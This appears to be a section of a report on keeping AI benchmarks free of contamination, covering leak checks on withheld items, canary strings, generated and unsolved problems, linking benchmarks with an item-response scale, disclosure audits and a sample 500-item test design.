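| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |

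The 10-point difference on Tiers 1–3 is in the direction a leak would produce, but its standard error is about 7.5 points, and Epoch AI reports that it is not statistically significant. On Tier 4, both models did better on the withheld problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* finds no evidence of overfitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro result.

That conclusion is fair, but the result does not rule out a modest advantage. If the two groups of Tier 4 problems were equally hard, a difference as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The withheld problems are therefore probably easier, which could hide some benefit from access to the others. Testing a model from another company would show how much easier they are.

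Epoch AI let models search the web in a Tier 4 test because the problems are not public, so a search cannot find the answers. The ARC Prize Foundation forbids web search because a model's queries could put all or part of a private task on the web. Epoch's choice makes its test more realistic but carries that risk.

### Encryption, canary strings and licences

Many test owners want other researchers to be able to download a test without it ending up in training data. In 2023, Jacovi and colleagues recommended encrypting the files and adding a licence that forbids redistributing them in readable form. They also advised evaluators not to test closed models whose owners offer no way to keep the data out of training. The foundation followed much the same principle when it declined to test Fable 5.

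Encryption and canary strings can both fail. GPQA questions got into ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's training data despite password protection, and parts of BIG-Bench got into GPT-4's despite a canary string. A licence gives a test's owner grounds for complaint, but the owner first has to discover the breach.

These measures take almost no effort and probably prevent some accidental leaks. No one can tell how many from the known cases, because prevented leaks leave no evidence.

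### Replacing and generating items

Replacing test items limits how long a leak can inflate scores. ARC Prize releases a new version of ARC-AGI about once a year, but models have improved nearly as fast. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, sixteen months after that version appeared. LiveCodeBench instead adds new contest problems continuously.

Replacing old test items with new ones takes a lot of work. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation had ten people try each task and kept only the tasks that at least two of them completed. Replacement also makes it hard to compare scores from different years.

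A program can generate test items with little effort. For example, a template for a word problem with two numbers between 10 and 99 yields 8,100 versions, and the program calculates the answer to each. Items generated on the day of the test can't leak beforehand. However, a mistake in the program could make every answer wrong.

Angulo and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators publish the procedure that generates their test items, so that anyone can make a fresh test. They argue that this protects against leaked items, outcomes already known at the time of training, and familiar question patterns. The claim about leaked items is sound, but the account in *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that publishing the procedure could make familiar patterns a bigger problem. A developer could use the procedure to generate a million examples and train a model on them. Fresh items would expose a model that had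 memorised particular names and numbers, but not one that had practised the template.

### Tasks that nobody has solved

A test stays useful longer if it includes tasks that current models can't do, but it also needs easier ones to avoid a floor effect. Each ARC-AGI-3 task combines both in a series of levels, which starts with an easy introduction and gives later levels more weight. With five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so a model that completes only the first two, as efficiently as a person, scores 3/15, or 20%.

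The scoring rule removes much of this protection. It divides the number of moves a person needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes twice as many moves as a person gets a quarter of the credit, so its score for the same two levels falls to 5%. With five times as many moves, the score is 0.8%. A model could therefore make real progress while its score stayed close to zero, much as all-or-nothing scoring hid progress in small models. Also reporting the number of completed levels would show this progress.

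Another option is to use problems that no one has solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems describes such a set, for which programs check proposed solutions. No answers exist to leak, and developers can fairly try a problem thousands of times, because a correct solution is a real discovery. But each solution leaves the test with one fewer problem, and most models will score zero. Epoch sells access to the checking programs to help pay for new problems, and promises to offer it to everyone on the same terms.

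### Difficulty, secrecy and wrong answers

The harder a problem is, the fewer people can check its answer, and keeping the problem secret reduces that number further. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 current problems, and by agreement it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned problems with anyone else. Many of the errors in the original problems were found only once stronger models gave answers that differed from the key. During the GPT-5.2 Pro test, for example, Epoch found faults in two problems and concluded that the model should have received credit for both.

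A test's owner can get much of the benefit of both secrecy and outside checking by paying independent experts to solve the private items under a confidentiality agreement. This costs more than publishing the items, and other people still have to trust the result.

### Linking tests on one scale

Replacing a test need not break the record if enough models take both the old test and the new one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their work, which Google DeepMind funded, uses a formula much like the one for single items in item response theory:

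score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each model has one ability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Software then finds the values that best fit all the scores.

In the following example, the old test has a difficulty of 0, and both tests have a slope of 1.

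| Model | Old test | New test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not taken | 73% | 4 |

The old test determines the abilities of A and B. Their scores on the new test imply that its difficulty is 3, which gives model C an ability of 4. C would have scored 98% on the old test, making it hard to distinguish from an even better model.

The new test needs at least two shared models, because it has two unknown values, its difficulty and its slope. Real scores contain errors, so in practice it needs more. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark, and excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. When they relaxed this rule, the ability estimates stayed similar, but more of them were implausibly high or low.

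The shared models should also score well away from the floor and ceiling of both tests. If A's score of 5% could as easily be 3% or 7%, its estimated ability could be anywhere from 3.5 to 2.6 below the new test's difficulty. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had scored well on them yet. A new test should therefore start while the best models still make many mistakes on the old one.

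### How a leak spreads along the scale

The effects of contamination follow from the formula, although Ho and colleagues did not simulate them. Suppose model B has a true ability of 1 and should score 73% on the old test, but a leak raises its score to 84%. Its estimated ability becomes 1.65. If B then scores 50% on the new test, the software gives that test a difficulty of 1.65 instead of 1. A clean model that takes only the new test and also scores 50% gets an ability of 1.65 too, although it never saw the leaked items.

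The error of 0.65 is more than a year of progress, since the best models' ability rose by about 0.55 a year. It is this large because B is the only model that took both tests. If ten equally informative models had taken both, and only B had trained on the leaked material, the error in the new test's difficulty would be roughly a tenth as large. If the leak had raised all the models' scores, it would mainly have made the old test seem easier, and would have changed the estimates of their relative abilities much less. A leak that affects only newer models is the worst case, because it looks like faster progress.

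Ho and colleagues checked whether developers' attention to particular benchmarks had distorted the ability scale. They estimated models' abilities separately from benchmarks with and without scores reported by major developers. Estimated abilities were 0.12 higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two months of progress at the recent rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that any such distortion is small, though the check cannot detect leaks that affected both groups of benchmarks equally.

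Faults in the tests also affect the scale. Its formula lets scores run from 0% to 100%, so it does not account for lucky guesses or wrong answer keys. A single number for ability also cannot describe a model that is unusually good at one kind of task. Claude models, for instance, did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test that uses images.

### How little evaluators disclose

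Readers can judge these protections only if evaluators report them. Angulo and colleagues collected 41 documents, 21 from seven organisations and 20 evaluation papers. Two people from outside the design team recorded what each document disclosed about the evaluation behind its first capability score. The disclosure rates cover the 38 documents that remained after exclusions.

| Disclosed about the evaluation | In full | In full or in part |
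|---|---|---|
| Leaked test items | 5% | 21% |
| Leaked source documents | 0% | 11% |
| Outcomes known at training time | 8% | 16% |
| Familiar question patterns | 8% | 11% |
| Answers found during the test (21 documents where this was possible) | 5% | 38% |

No document addressed all five routes, but the two coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight things they coded, with a median of 0.21. One coder later repeated some of the work and agreed with their own earlier answers at 0.84.

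Some of the low kappa values make the coders' agreement look worse than it was. For source documents, the coders agreed 79% of the time, but kappa was 0.00 because they nearly always recorded that the information was missing. For answers found during a test, they agreed only 55% of the time, often because they could not settle whether the question applied.

The individual percentages are therefore rough, but the main finding is more secure. Even counting every partial mention, only about four of the 38 documents mentioned source documents, so at most about four could have covered all five routes. The audit shows only that evaluators seldom reported precautions; they may still have taken them. Angulo and colleagues propose a standard form that accepts "unknown" as an answer, which would at least show whether evaluators had considered a question but couldn't answer it, or had never considered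 it.

### A specification for a 500-item test

Suppose a team wants to compare leading models on problems with short answers that software can check. The numbers below are one reasonable set of choices.

The team writes about 800 candidate items and tries them on ten pilot models from at least four developers. It runs open models on its own computers and sends items to closed models only under no-retention agreements. Several of the open models should have finished training before anyone wrote the items, so they can later serve as clean references. The team then chooses 500 items to match this range of difficulty.

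| Group | Items | Best pilot model's accuracy | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Medium | 150 | 45% | 67.5 |
| Hard | 150 | 15% | 22.5 |
| Unsolved | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Whole test | 500 | 34% | 170 |

A starting score of 30% to 40% for the best model leaves room for improvement, and easy items keep weaker models off the floor. The weakest model the team wants to rank should score at least 10%.

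Two experts solve every item without seeing the key, and a third solves the 100 items that every pilot model got wrong, since wrong keys are most likely there. Outside reviewers then check 100 of the 500 items, chosen at random. The team accepts the test if the reviewers find at most one wrong key, and otherwise rechecks every item. A test with 25 wrong keys would pass about one time in 40, and a test with five would pass about three times in four.

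The team randomly splits each difficulty group into three sets, using the same proportions for every group. It publishes 50 items as examples, uses 300 for regular scoring and holds 150 in reserve, so 90% of the test is private. All files contain a canary string. Models have no web access during the test, and reviewers read a sample of transcripts for signs that a model found an answer. On 300 items, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 3 points. If the models' item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the team should treat two models less than about 6 points apart as tied.

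Once a year, the team tests the leading models on the reserve items and compares the results with their regular scores. It uses the clean reference models to check whether one set is harder. For a model that solves half the items, the standard error of the gap is about 5 points, so the check will miss most leaks that add less than 10 points. Testing a closed model also exposes the reserve items to its developer, so the team then moves them into the regular set, retires the 150 oldest regular items and writes 150 new ones for the reserve.

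The team publishes its retirement rule before it tests any model for the leaderboard. It starts building a successor when the test launches, because waiting for high scores would leave too little time. When the best model reaches 60%, the team runs at least eight models on both the old test and its successor, including several that score between 20% and 80% on each. The team stops using the old test to rank the leading models when one of them reaches 85%, when the leak check shows an unexplained gap of more than 10 points for models from two developers, or when reviewers find that more than 5% of the answer keys are wrong.

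At a score of 85%, the best model would still fail 45 of the 300 regular items. If 3% of the keys were wrong, about nine of those failures would be due to errors in the test, leaving about 36 items for a better model to solve. Setting the retirement rule in advance also stops the owner from timing retirement to suit a funder or a favoured company. After retirement, the team publishes all the items, keys and model answers so outsiders can check the results they had to take on trust.
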